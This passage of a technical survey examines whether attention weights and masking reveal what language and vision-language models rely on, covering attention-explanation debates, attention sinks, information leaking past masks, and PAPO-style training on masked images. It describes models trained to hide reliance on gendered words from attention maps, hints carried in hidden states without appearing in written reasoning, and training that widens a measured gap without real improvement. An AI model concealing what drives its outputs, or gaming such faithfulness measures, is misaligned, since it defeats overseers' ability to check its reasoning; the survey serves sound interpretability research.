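Attention masking seems to avoid most of the trouble with planted values and edited digits, because it inserts nothing and only stops some positions from attending to others. Whether the resulting gap measures reliance depends on how attention relates to the information a model uses. In 2019, researchers debated a simpler version of this question, whether attention weights explain a prediction. Most of their work used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, but much of what they found also applies to cutting attention.

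### Do the weights give the reasons?

The usual model in the debate was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions and carries a running state. The hidden state at each word can therefore contain information about every other word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. A heat map of the weights may not show which words the prediction depended on, because each weight applies to a hidden state that can also contain information about other words.

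In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions, both of which this reading requires.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which show how fast the output changes with each word, and with leave-one-out scores, which show how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews from IMDb, attention and gradients had an average tau of 0.37, so they agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across the datasets, average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent network and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately.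 Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but it isn't clear why noise alone would affect the recurrent network so much more.

For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by at most one percentage point. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 0.01. They found such alternatives for many inputs on every task. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change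 the output.

Suppose, for example, that a model reads "what a waste", and that the final layer gives each word's hidden state a score, with negative scores counting towards a bad review. If the network processes words separately, the scores might be 0, 0 and −6. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 then give a total of −4.8, or a 0.01 probability of a positive review, while moving all the attention to "what" gives 0.5. If a recurrent network has already carried the negative sentiment into every hidden state, all three scores might be −4.8, and any attention weights then give 0.01. Deleting "waste" from the input would still change the prediction, because the other two hidden states also depend on it.

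### Erasing what the model attends to

On this account, cutting attention to a word should matter less when the network has already mixed that word with others. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) provides evidence for this. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one, which is equivalent to an attention mask. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training, so the rescaling was an early precaution against the off-distribution problem.

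In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight left the classification unchanged for at least 84% of documents on each of four datasets. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because documents contain repeated information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

They then removed items in order of attention weight until the classification changed. Recurrent models that attended to individual words often kept the same classification until a large share of the words was removed. The classification changed sooner in models that combined information only from neighbouring words, and sooner still in models that didn't combine information across words. Repetition in the documents doesn't explain these differences.

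Attention was also a poor guide to which items to remove. In every model that mixed words, removing items by gradient changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as removing them by attention weight did. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Weights that the model would not produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence of weak correlation but object to the alternative attention weights. A trained component computes a model's attention, and the rest of the model learns alongside it. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each input, so they didn't show that any single model would produce them. Ablation draws a similar objection, that it puts a network into a state it never otherwise enters. Jain and Wallace note that the attention component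 might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

Alternative attention weights are also easy to find when the output is a single number. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. The weights must add up to one and preserve one weighted total, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

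"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests that give the attention weights less freedom. One sets all the attention weights equal and retrains the model. On two news datasets this barely lowered accuracy, so the model had little need of attention, and those datasets are of little use for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions. Another test trains eight models that differ only in their random starting weights, to measure how much attention varies from that alone. It varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

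A third test gives the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and is forced to use those weights. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler model. The table shows this model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Anemia is another set of hospital records, and SST contains sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
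|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat those that the simpler model learned for itself, which is good evidence that they say something about which words matter. The last row comes from the fourth test, which trains a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. Its loss is

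$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \parallel \alpha_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a prediction, $\alpha$ is a set of attention weights, and TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is just the difference between the two probabilities. The loss has the same form as an objective that widens a counterfactual gap. One term preserves the output and the other rewards a divergence inside the model.

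On IMDb, this training moved the attention weights almost as far from the originals as possible. The model's F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. But the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the adversarial weights, worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as support for ordinary attention, since the adversarial weights don't account for the data as well as the originals do. That seems right for ordinary models, but the result also matters for designing a training signal, because it shows that a model can keep its predictions after training has made its attention weights useless as a guide.

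The freedom has limits. On the diabetes records, an equally strong push lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention patterns on those tasks.

### Penalties and rewards on attention weights

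In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalized models during training for attending to words they were not supposed to use, such as those revealing a person's gender. The penalty removed nearly all the attention to these words in most of the models, including transformers, with little loss of accuracy. The models still relied on the words, since they did better than models that had no access to them. People who saw the resulting attention heat maps no longer suspected that gender had influenced the predictions.

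Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that networks can use forbidden words while giving them little attention. Networks that mix words before the attention layer can pass information from the forbidden words to neighbouring positions. Networks without this mixing tend to make the vectors at the forbidden words larger, which compensates for their small attention weights.

In the landmark example from earlier, the attention head gave "Tower" a weight of 0.75 and "is" a weight of 0.25, and it output (3, 2). Suppose a penalty drives the weight on "Tower" down to 0.01. If training also changes the value vector at "Tower" from (4, 2) to (300, 2), the head still outputs (3, 2). The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and the penalty applies only to the weight, so gradient descent can compensate by making the vector larger.

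A reward for paying attention has the same weakness. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that in models that answer questions about pictures, a few patches often receive much of the attention given to the picture. At the layer where this was strongest, they held 29% to 77% of that attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the attention output, because their value vectors are small. A reward for attending to the picture would count the attention to these patches in full. In the same paper, an edit that moved their attention to the rest of the picture raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged. The models hadn't been trained with the edit, so they couldn't have learned to use the extra attention. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model attending more to an object is making more use of it.

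Cutting attention is a better test than reading the weights. If the edge from "in" to "Tower" is cut, the head loses the same amount whether the contribution was 0.01 × 300 or 0.75 × 4, so enlarging the vector no longer hides how much the head uses "Tower". AtManRL has this advantage over a reward on raw attention weights because it scores reasoning tokens by what happens to the answer when a mask suppresses them. But cutting attention to a word doesn't remove information that has already moved from it to other words. When Pruthi and colleagues cut the little attention that a recurrent model still gave to gendered pronouns, its accuracy hardly fell, while a model that couldn't mix information between words dropped to about chance.

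### Information that gets past a cut

Transformers mix information across positions at every layer, so the same information can move between positions many times in one run. Geva and colleagues designed attention knockout to find where information propagates, not where it is located. Cutting an attention edge between two positions tests whether information passed directly from one to the other in the layers where the edge is cut.

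The choice of layers matters because information blocked in one layer can cross in the next. Geva and colleagues blocked windows of nine neighbouring layers in one model and five in the other. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), a study of a model trained on a symbolic reasoning task, also blocks more than one layer to avoid leakage. Information can also leak in Mamba, a language model design without attention, because it blends each token's state with those of its neighbours. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that after one token is blocked, the next three states can still pass on its information.

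Even when the answer tokens are blocked from attending to the prompt in every layer, information from the prompt can still reach them through the hidden states of the reasoning tokens. The mask that Jia and colleagues use to hide the prompt from the answer leaves this indirect route open.

If $H(P, C)$ stands for the hidden states at the reasoning positions, computed from prompt $P$ and reasoning text $C$, the mask gives

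$$p\big(A \mid C, H(P, C)\big) \quad \text{and not} \quad p(A \mid C).$$

A small gap between the full and masked runs therefore doesn't show that the text contains everything the answer needed from the prompt.

#### Measuring the leak

*MEMENTO* (2026) measures how much information can travel this way. It trains language models to reason in blocks and to write a short summary after each one. Once the summary is complete, a mask hides the block from all later tokens, which saves memory. Later tokens can still attend to the summary, and the model computed the summary's keys and values while the block was still visible.

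To test whether this mattered, the researchers kept every summary's text the same but recomputed its keys and values with the blocks hidden. They used a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The second figure comes from eight attempts per problem, but a 15-point drop is too large to be sampling noise.

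Part of the drop may be an artifact, because the model had trained on summaries computed with the blocks visible and the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. A second experiment avoids this problem by reading information from the run without changing it. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning text, then trained a small network to recover the digits from the keys and values at each summary. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

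| Summary examined | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First, written before the passcode appeared | about 10% | about 10% |
| Second, which could read the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, which could not read the passcode | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The summaries' text was unrelated to the passcode. The information reached the third summary through the hidden states of the second, despite the mask. In the smaller model, recovery from the third summary was close to chance at the fourth layer (10.8%) and reached 26.5% at the last, as expected if information needs several layers to make two hops.

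In a four-layer toy model, the leak stayed constant during training while performance on the task improved. This suggests that the leak comes from the architecture and that the model doesn't have to learn it. That is a difficulty for a training method that penalises any change when the prompt is hidden, because the indirect route exists before training starts and the penalty never acts on it.

A cut can still remove information the model needs. *Random Attention* (2026) compares ways of discarding stored keys and values while a model reasons, again to save memory. Discarding those for the prompt was catastrophic for accuracy, but discarding a random subset of those for the reasoning wasn't. Leaked information is therefore a poor substitute for the prompt, at least when the model loses the prompt partway through its reasoning and has to write the rest without it.

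#### Rerunning the model on the text

A researcher can block the indirect route by giving the model only the reasoning text, so that it computes new hidden states. In the earlier example, a planted hint pointed to option B, and the model stored the hint in its hidden state at the word "carefully" without mentioning it in the text.

| Run | What the answer can draw on | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
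| Full run | Prompt, text and hidden states | 0.97 |
| Answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt | Text, and hidden states that have read the prompt | 0.97 |
| Model reruns on the text alone | Text, and hidden states computed from it | 0.25 |

The attention mask gives a gap of zero and the rerun gives 1.22 nats. But the rerun has the model read reasoning without a question, which is unusual input. The reasoning alone may not show that there were four options or what they were, and in a real model some of the 1.22 nats would be an artifact of the unusual input. Rerunning with the question but without the hint makes the input more natural, but the researcher has to know which part of the prompt is suspect.

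The hidden states also complicate the opposite test, where a designer hides the reasoning and wants the answer to change. The mask removes both the text and everything stored at its positions. If the answer depended on a hint stored at "carefully", hiding the reasoning would produce a large gap, and the designer would conclude that the model relied on its written reasoning. The passcode experiment shows that these positions can hold a lot of information that isn't in the text.

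### Tokens with little content that the model still needs

A cut can also have far too large an effect. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to process very long texts with limited memory. They tried the obvious method, keeping keys and values only for the most recent tokens, with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a 65,000-token book. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

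Perplexity was 5,158 with only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 with the last 1,020 plus the first four tokens of the book. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it to 5.60. The model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content made little difference.

Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and trace them to softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to one even when no token is relevant. The model learns to put the spare attention on the first tokens because nearly every later position can read them.

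Suppose an attention head gives a sink token a score of 5 and three ordinary tokens scores of 0. The sink gets a weight of 0.98 and the others get about 0.007 each. If the sink's value vector is zero and the others each hold the number 3, the head outputs 0.06. Blocking the sink gives each of the three tokens a third of the attention, and the head outputs 3, about 50 times its normal output. Blocking removed no content, but later layers now receive a strong signal that the head normally suppresses.

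Rebuilding the keys and values from only the recent tokens performs well even though the model loses the same early text, so the failure comes from missing sinks, not missing information. Presumably the first token in the shortened text becomes a new sink. Two ways of removing the same content can therefore have very different effects.

The size of the error depends heavily on the model. The next table comes from a longer test on many books. The last column shows how much the average loss per token rises when the first tokens are missing.

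| Model | Perplexity without the first tokens | With the first four | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 9.59 | 5.86 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 3.42 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 | 0.58 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 0.39 |

A pretraining experiment by Xiao and colleagues is even more relevant to using ablations in training. They trained three 160-million-parameter models that differed only in how they handled sinks. One was standard, one had a special learned token at the start of every text, and one used a modified softmax whose weights can add up to less than one. With the first four tokens available, all three had almost the same perplexity, between 18.01 and 18.05. Without those tokens, perplexity rose to 27.87 for the standard model, 1,235 for the model with the learned token, and 29,214 for the model with the modified softmax.

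So three models can perform almost identically in normal use and differ by a factor of about a thousand when attention to the hidden tokens is blocked. These trained networks illustrate the underdetermination argument, though nobody designed them to. An objective that rewarded a large gap between normal and blocked performance would favour the third model over the first by about 7 nats per token, although the difference has nothing to do with using the content of the hidden tokens.

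#### How far the problem extends

A mask that hides the whole prompt from the answer will usually hide the first token too. Leaving the first few positions visible is an easy precaution, provided they contain only a standard marker or other text that is the same in every case. However, researchers disagree about what sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one account in which a sink is an empty position for unneeded attention, and another in which the model uses it to store information for later. If the second account is right for a given model, a visible sink could become another route for the leak.

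Sinks, heads in which every position attends to the first token, can also mislead researchers who use interventions to find important components. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked the attention heads of Pythia models by how much intervening on each changed the probability of the right token. Many of the top-ranked heads were sinks, and the researchers had to devise a rule to exclude them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that many such heads do little useful work, even though removing the first token can badly damage a model trained to rely on it. Removing a head can therefore give the opposite impression of whether sinks matter from removing a token.

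Some models are much less sensitive to losing their sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by repeatedly refining all positions instead of writing from left to right. Their sinks move between steps, and masking them does little harm. Removing sinks in an image made little difference in most of the models that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined, where the attention went mainly to a sink in the text that was still available. One exception was Google's Gemma-4, where the removal changed the output by a KL divergence of up to 0.53.

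Newer designs may remove the cause, because a gate on the attention output lets a head output nothing without a sink, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains. The same mask could then give a small gap in a gated model and a huge one in an older model, even if both used the hidden text equally.

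## What training against masked images taught vision-language models

When part of a picture is blanked out, the network computes every hidden state from the damaged input, so the missing content cannot influence the output indirectly, as it can with an attention mask. The best-documented attempt to train on the gap between a model's outputs for the original and masked images is Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), which Wang and colleagues released in July 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. PAPO raised scores on picture-based reasoning tests, but it also produced a clear case of a model widening the gap without the intended improvement. The experiments give weaker evidence on whether the trained models make better use of the picture's content.

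### One response, scored with two pictures

Wang and colleagues first used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model from Alibaba, and then read 200 of its mistakes. The model had misread the picture in 67% of them, for example by attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle, so they added a term meant to reward reading the picture well.

The model writes five responses to each question while it has the real picture. PAPO then blackens each small square patch of the picture with a probability of 60%. The same model reads the damaged copy and, without writing anything new, assigns a probability to each token of the response it already wrote. Training maximises

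$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{mask}}) - \eta_1 H[\pi] - \eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}],$$

where $\pi$ is the full run, $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ is the masked run, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The last two terms penalise entropy and are optional. The divergence covers every token of every response, including the wrong ones.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so PAPO estimates it from the tokens the model wrote. The printed estimator is $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is a response's probability in the full run divided by its probability in the masked run. The formula comes from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), but PAPO's printed ratio is inverted. To estimate the stated divergence from text sampled from the full run, Schulman's formula needs the masked probability divided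 by the full one. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* defines the ratio as Schulman does.

| Full probability ÷ masked probability | Printed estimator | Schulman's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.62 |

The printed version grows in proportion to the ratio, whereas Schulman's grows with its logarithm. If the ratio is already 100 and the masked probability falls by another tenth, the printed estimate rises by 11 and Schulman's by 0.1. On average, the printed version doesn't give the KL divergence at all, but

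$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1 - D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q).$$

In the traffic-light example, the full run gave (0.9, 0.1). With a sound masked run of (0.6, 0.4), this expression gives 0.15, which underestimates the true divergence of 0.23. If masking instead breaks the output and makes it confident in the other answer, at (0.01, 0.99), the expression gives 76, about twenty times the true 3.8.

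The mistake may be only in the paper, not in the training code. The code's documentation, *PAPO* (2025), also describes a default that changes how training can exploit the gap. The program stores the masked run's probabilities and doesn't recompute them during the update, so gradient descent treats them as fixed. This means the update can't directly make the masked run worse and acts on the full run instead, though it can still change the masked run indirectly because the two runs share weights.

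This pressure can work against the task reward. Suppose one of five responses is right, so GRPO gives its tokens a score of 2 and the tokens of the wrong responses a score of −0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the printed formula effectively adds 0.02 × ($r$ − 1) to each token's score. If a token in a wrong response is 100 times more likely with the real picture than with the masked one, its score rises by 1.98, so training makes it more probable even though the answer was wrong. With Schulman's ratio, the score rises by only 0.02 and the token still becomes less probable.

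### How much of the gain came from the masked pictures

Across five pairings of a base model with a training algorithm, PAPO raised average accuracy by 4.4% to 17.5% relative to the baseline. When Wang and colleagues classified mistakes by hand again, they counted 30.5% fewer misreadings of the picture. The PAPO model also correctly answered 41% of 60 questions on which the baseline had misread the picture. However, the models sample their answers at random, so the baseline would probably have corrected some of its misreadings on a second attempt too.

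The 17.5% figure is a misleading measure of what the masks contributed. It comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model (the reference penalty). The baseline run collapsed late in training, and an entropy penalty, which doesn't involve images, recovered most of the difference. The table also shows Wang and colleagues' results for GRPO without the reference penalty.

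| Comparison | Original baseline | Baseline after a non-visual change | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 7B, entropy penalty added | 55.01 | 62.27 | 63.16 |
| GRPO, 7B, reference penalty removed | 58.78 | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| GRPO, 3B, reference penalty removed | 47.92 | 50.18 | 53.15 |

In the first row, the entropy penalty alone accounts for 89% of the headline gain. In the second row, PAPO's advantage over the stronger baseline is 0.17 points. PAPO keeps an advantage of almost three points on the 3B model, which is the best evidence for it in these comparisons. However, in the last two rows, only the PAPO runs had entropy penalties.

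Wang and colleagues are encouraged by larger gains on tests that depend heavily on the picture, which improved by 8.0% to 19.1%. We'd expect this pattern if the model had learned to see better, but the non-visual changes produced it too. Adding only the entropy penalty to DAPO improved the vision-dependent tests by 17.7% and the general ones by 13.5%.

About three-fifths of the average gain of the 7B model trained with GRPO also comes from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. A run with weaker entropy penalties scored 92.50% on that test even though Wang and colleagues classed it as collapsed, so a model can score well there while failing in other ways.

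### When the gap becomes the goal

With $\gamma$ at 0.04, the 3B model collapsed to an average of 34.38, against 47.92 for the GRPO baseline. Entropy penalties couldn't prevent the collapse. Larger models were more sensitive to $\gamma$. At 0.02 the 3B model trained normally, while the 7B model collapsed unless it had extra regularisation.

The collapsed models filled their responses with unrelated tokens. The project page for *PAPO* includes a question about a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and one side of 2. The collapsed model mistook the unknown side for the hypotenuse, answered √29 instead of √21, and then produced long runs of typesetting commands. A judge model rated the collapsed 7B model's responses about 18% less related to the question than the baseline's. The per-token gap between real and masked pictures also varied 8.4 times as much.

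The damage appeared in the full run, where the task reward could detect it, and training rewards fell as well. This may have happened because the masked probabilities were stored. If gradient descent can't lower them directly, it can still widen the gap by making odd tokens much more probable in the full run. A trainer can catch this kind of collapse more easily than one where only the masked run gets worse, which inflates the gap while ordinary accuracy stays normal.

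When training collapsed, entropy rose on both masked and unmasked images, so Wang and colleagues penalised both entropies. In the 7B model, penalising only the entropy on unmasked images prevented collapse and gave an average score of 61.12, while penalising both gave 61.66. Penalising only the entropy on masked images delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In theory, the entropy penalty on the masked run is useful because it works like the masked-training loss described earlier, with the model's own responses as the targets. PAPO estimates the masked run's entropy from the log-probability of the response that the full run wrote, although the printed formula omits the minus sign. Lowering this estimate makes that response more probable under the mask, whereas the gap term makes it less probable. The penalty's weight of 0.05 exceeds the gap term's 0.02, so with the true KL divergence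 it would satisfy the condition for a sound masked run to be the best one.

In the default code, however, the masked probabilities are constants, so this penalty can't affect the update, but *PAPO*'s documentation reports a slight improvement from including it. If the published models used the default, the half-point difference between one penalty and two is probably chance variation between training runs.

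Differences of that size make it hard to rank the masking ratios. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the 3B averages were 48.78 for masks covering 40% of patches, 49.26 for 60%, 48.87 for 80% and 48.51 for a fully black picture. The evidence against using a fully black picture is stronger than these scores suggest, because training with one also collapsed faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model to attend to a picture regardless of its content, much as the earlier toy model checked only whether any reasoning was present. *PRPO* (2026) also found random patches better than a blurred, grey or missing picture for identifying which tokens depend on the image.

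### A test with pictures of noise

A model that had only learned to react to pictures might be distracted by irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues tested for this by attaching images of random noise to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text-only questions. The 3B model scored 40.74% after PAPO and 39.34% after GRPO, and the 7B model scored 50.55% after PAPO and 50.76% after GRPO, so PAPO didn't make the models noticeably easier to distract.

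The test can't show that the models use the content of a relevant picture, because a picture version of the toy model, which guesses only when it detects black patches, would also pass.

Wang and colleagues also found that PAPO models attended more to the image and less to its empty areas, but reinforcement learning without a masking penalty can have a similar effect. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in four environments. Attention to visual tokens increased in the language-model layers, while probes of the vision encoder, which first processes the picture, showed relatively little change. Adding a fixed attention bias to the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement in answering visual questions, so attention contributed to that improvement. The increased attention in PAPO models could therefore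 be useful without being specific to training with masks.

### The control with irrelevant regions

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) re-examined two training methods, HINT and SCR. Both use human annotations to identify the parts of a picture that matter, then train the model so that its answer is more sensitive to those parts. They measure sensitivity with gradients instead of ablations, but like PAPO, they aim to make a model rely on the picture.

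The methods had raised accuracy by eight to ten points on VQA-CPv2, a test built so that the common answers differ between training and test. A model that has memorised which answers usually follow which questions therefore does badly. Shrestha and colleagues used the same methods to train models on the wrong regions, by inverting the human importance scores or replacing them with random numbers.

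| Regions that training emphasised | HINT accuracy | SCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, from human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training with the wrong image regions produced the same gain as training with the right ones. The versions of each method also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about nine in ten.

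Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked as regularisation, by disrupting the memorised link between questions and answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test, accuracy on new questions also fell, from 64.4% to 61.3%. The team then dropped the annotations and, alongside normal training, trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the examples. The model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, about the same as with the grounding methods.

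Training on the relevant annotations improved grounding somewhat. Models trained on them were more likely than the other versions to be most sensitive to a relevant region when they answered correctly, but this was true of only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR. The improvement in grounding didn't explain the improvement in accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) objects that such experiments give grounding methods little chance to succeed. For many training and test questions, the features the model receives lack the necessary visual information. The usual way of matching annotations to objects also includes irrelevant neighbours. In GQA, another dataset of questions about pictures, it marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the match also considered what the objects were. Noisy annotations could hide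 a real advantage of relevant regions over random ones, but they don't explain why random regions raised accuracy by eight or nine points, so the objection doesn't undermine the main finding.

PAPO's experiments don't include an equivalent control. Entropy penalties are a useful comparison with non-visual regularisation, but they change the objective in a different way. The comparison of masks is closer to such a control. Wang and colleagues used a second network to find and mask the most salient patches, which improved the 3B average by 1.0%, against 3.0% for random masks. Targeting important content therefore didn't help, but this doesn't test the masking of irrelevant regions, because a random mask over 60% of a picture also hides much of what matters.

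A closer equivalent would replace every training picture with a plain grey canvas and keep PAPO's penalty. The black patches would then hide no information, so any gap between the two runs would be an artifact. If PAPO on grey canvases beat GRPO on the same canvases by as much as ordinary PAPO beats ordinary GRPO, with accuracy measured on real pictures, the penalty's contribution would have to be regularisation.

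### Blind training and the later methods

Several experiments in 2026 trained models without useful pictures, using only the task reward. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on geometry problems with GRPO and tested every model with the real diagrams. The 3B model started at 17.5% accuracy. Training with the real diagrams added 23.8 percentage points, while training with grey canvases added 12.5, or 52% of the gain from real diagrams. For a 7B model, the share was 78%.

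These gains nearly vanished when the models were tested without pictures. Much of a model's improvement can therefore come from training without pictures, even if the model needs a picture to answer. One explanation is that training improved how the model uses text or reasons, and that these skills help only when the picture supplies the facts it needs.

The result extends beyond one dataset. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, masked every training image in a set of physics problems and still improved accuracy on problems with unmasked images. Their further controls suggest that the gains came from leftover clues in the wording and regularities in the dataset. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) found improvements from training on either blank or randomly substituted images.

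PAPO and its GRPO baseline both train on real pictures, so this kind of learning should help both and doesn't directly explain the difference between them. But it makes higher accuracy on these tests weak evidence of better perception. In two longer runs by Ye and colleagues with real diagrams, geometry accuracy rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, while the models got worse at locating a named point on a plot and reading its coordinate. On pairs of plots that differed in one fact, the models' success rate fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%.

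Other researchers have changed PAPO's loss. Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, object that its divergence is unbounded and that applying it to wrong responses reinforces misreadings. Their method acts only on correct responses, and only on the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most when information disappears from the picture. It also adds a third run on a gently altered picture, for example one with slightly different colours or a small rotation. If $D_+$ is the divergence from that run and $D_-$ the divergence from the run on a masked or heavily cropped picture, the loss for one token is

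$$\ln\left(1 + e^{(D_+ - D_-)/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. With $\tau = 1$ and $D_+ = 0.05$, raising $D_-$ from 2 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.133 to 0.007, and no further increase can gain more than that last 0.007. A model also can't do well just by reacting to every change in a picture. It could still learn to recognise black patches, since the gentle alterations don't produce any.

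In a comparison on seven tests, the 3B model averaged 40.0% with CPPO, 38.1% with PAPO and 37.8% with GRPO. PAPO's advantage over GRPO was much smaller than in its original evaluation, though the tests were different. Rezaei and colleagues also trained GRPO for twice as long, and it still did worse than CPPO, so extra computation doesn't explain CPPO's gain. They didn't use irrelevant masks as a control.

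*Perception Without Engagement* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar divergence to video and explicitly blocks gradients through the corrupted run. One of its tests replaces the clips that show an event's causes with clips that are generated from text descriptions of those causes and don't fit the surrounding scene. The model is then supposed to answer that none of the listed events was the cause. Existing models often kept the original answer, even though they could describe the generated clips accurately. Because the test uses no blank frames, a model can't pass it just by detecting them. But the generated clips still show the described events, so a model that keeps its answer may be using the video and overlooking only the change of scene.

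A control can also give a clear positive result. Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on plots where it had to find, for example, the lowest point and report its horizontal coordinate. Each plot was paired with another that had the same question, and in many pairs moving the point changed the answer. The reward depended only on correctness and format and did not use a masked run. On plots more crowded than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Models trained on grey canvases had gained essentially nothing after 30 steps, even when tested with the real plots.

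## What training against masked or edited reasoning taught language models

A model may not need its written working to solve a mathematics problem. Two groups tried to make the answer depend on the working, using counterfactuals in very different ways. Jia and colleagues block or weaken the route from the prompt to the answer during training, and reward only results. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, corrupt the working and reward the model when its answer changes.

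### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues want a chain of thought $C$, which comes between a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$, to have three properties:

- It is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once we know the reasoning, so that the mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
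- It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer.

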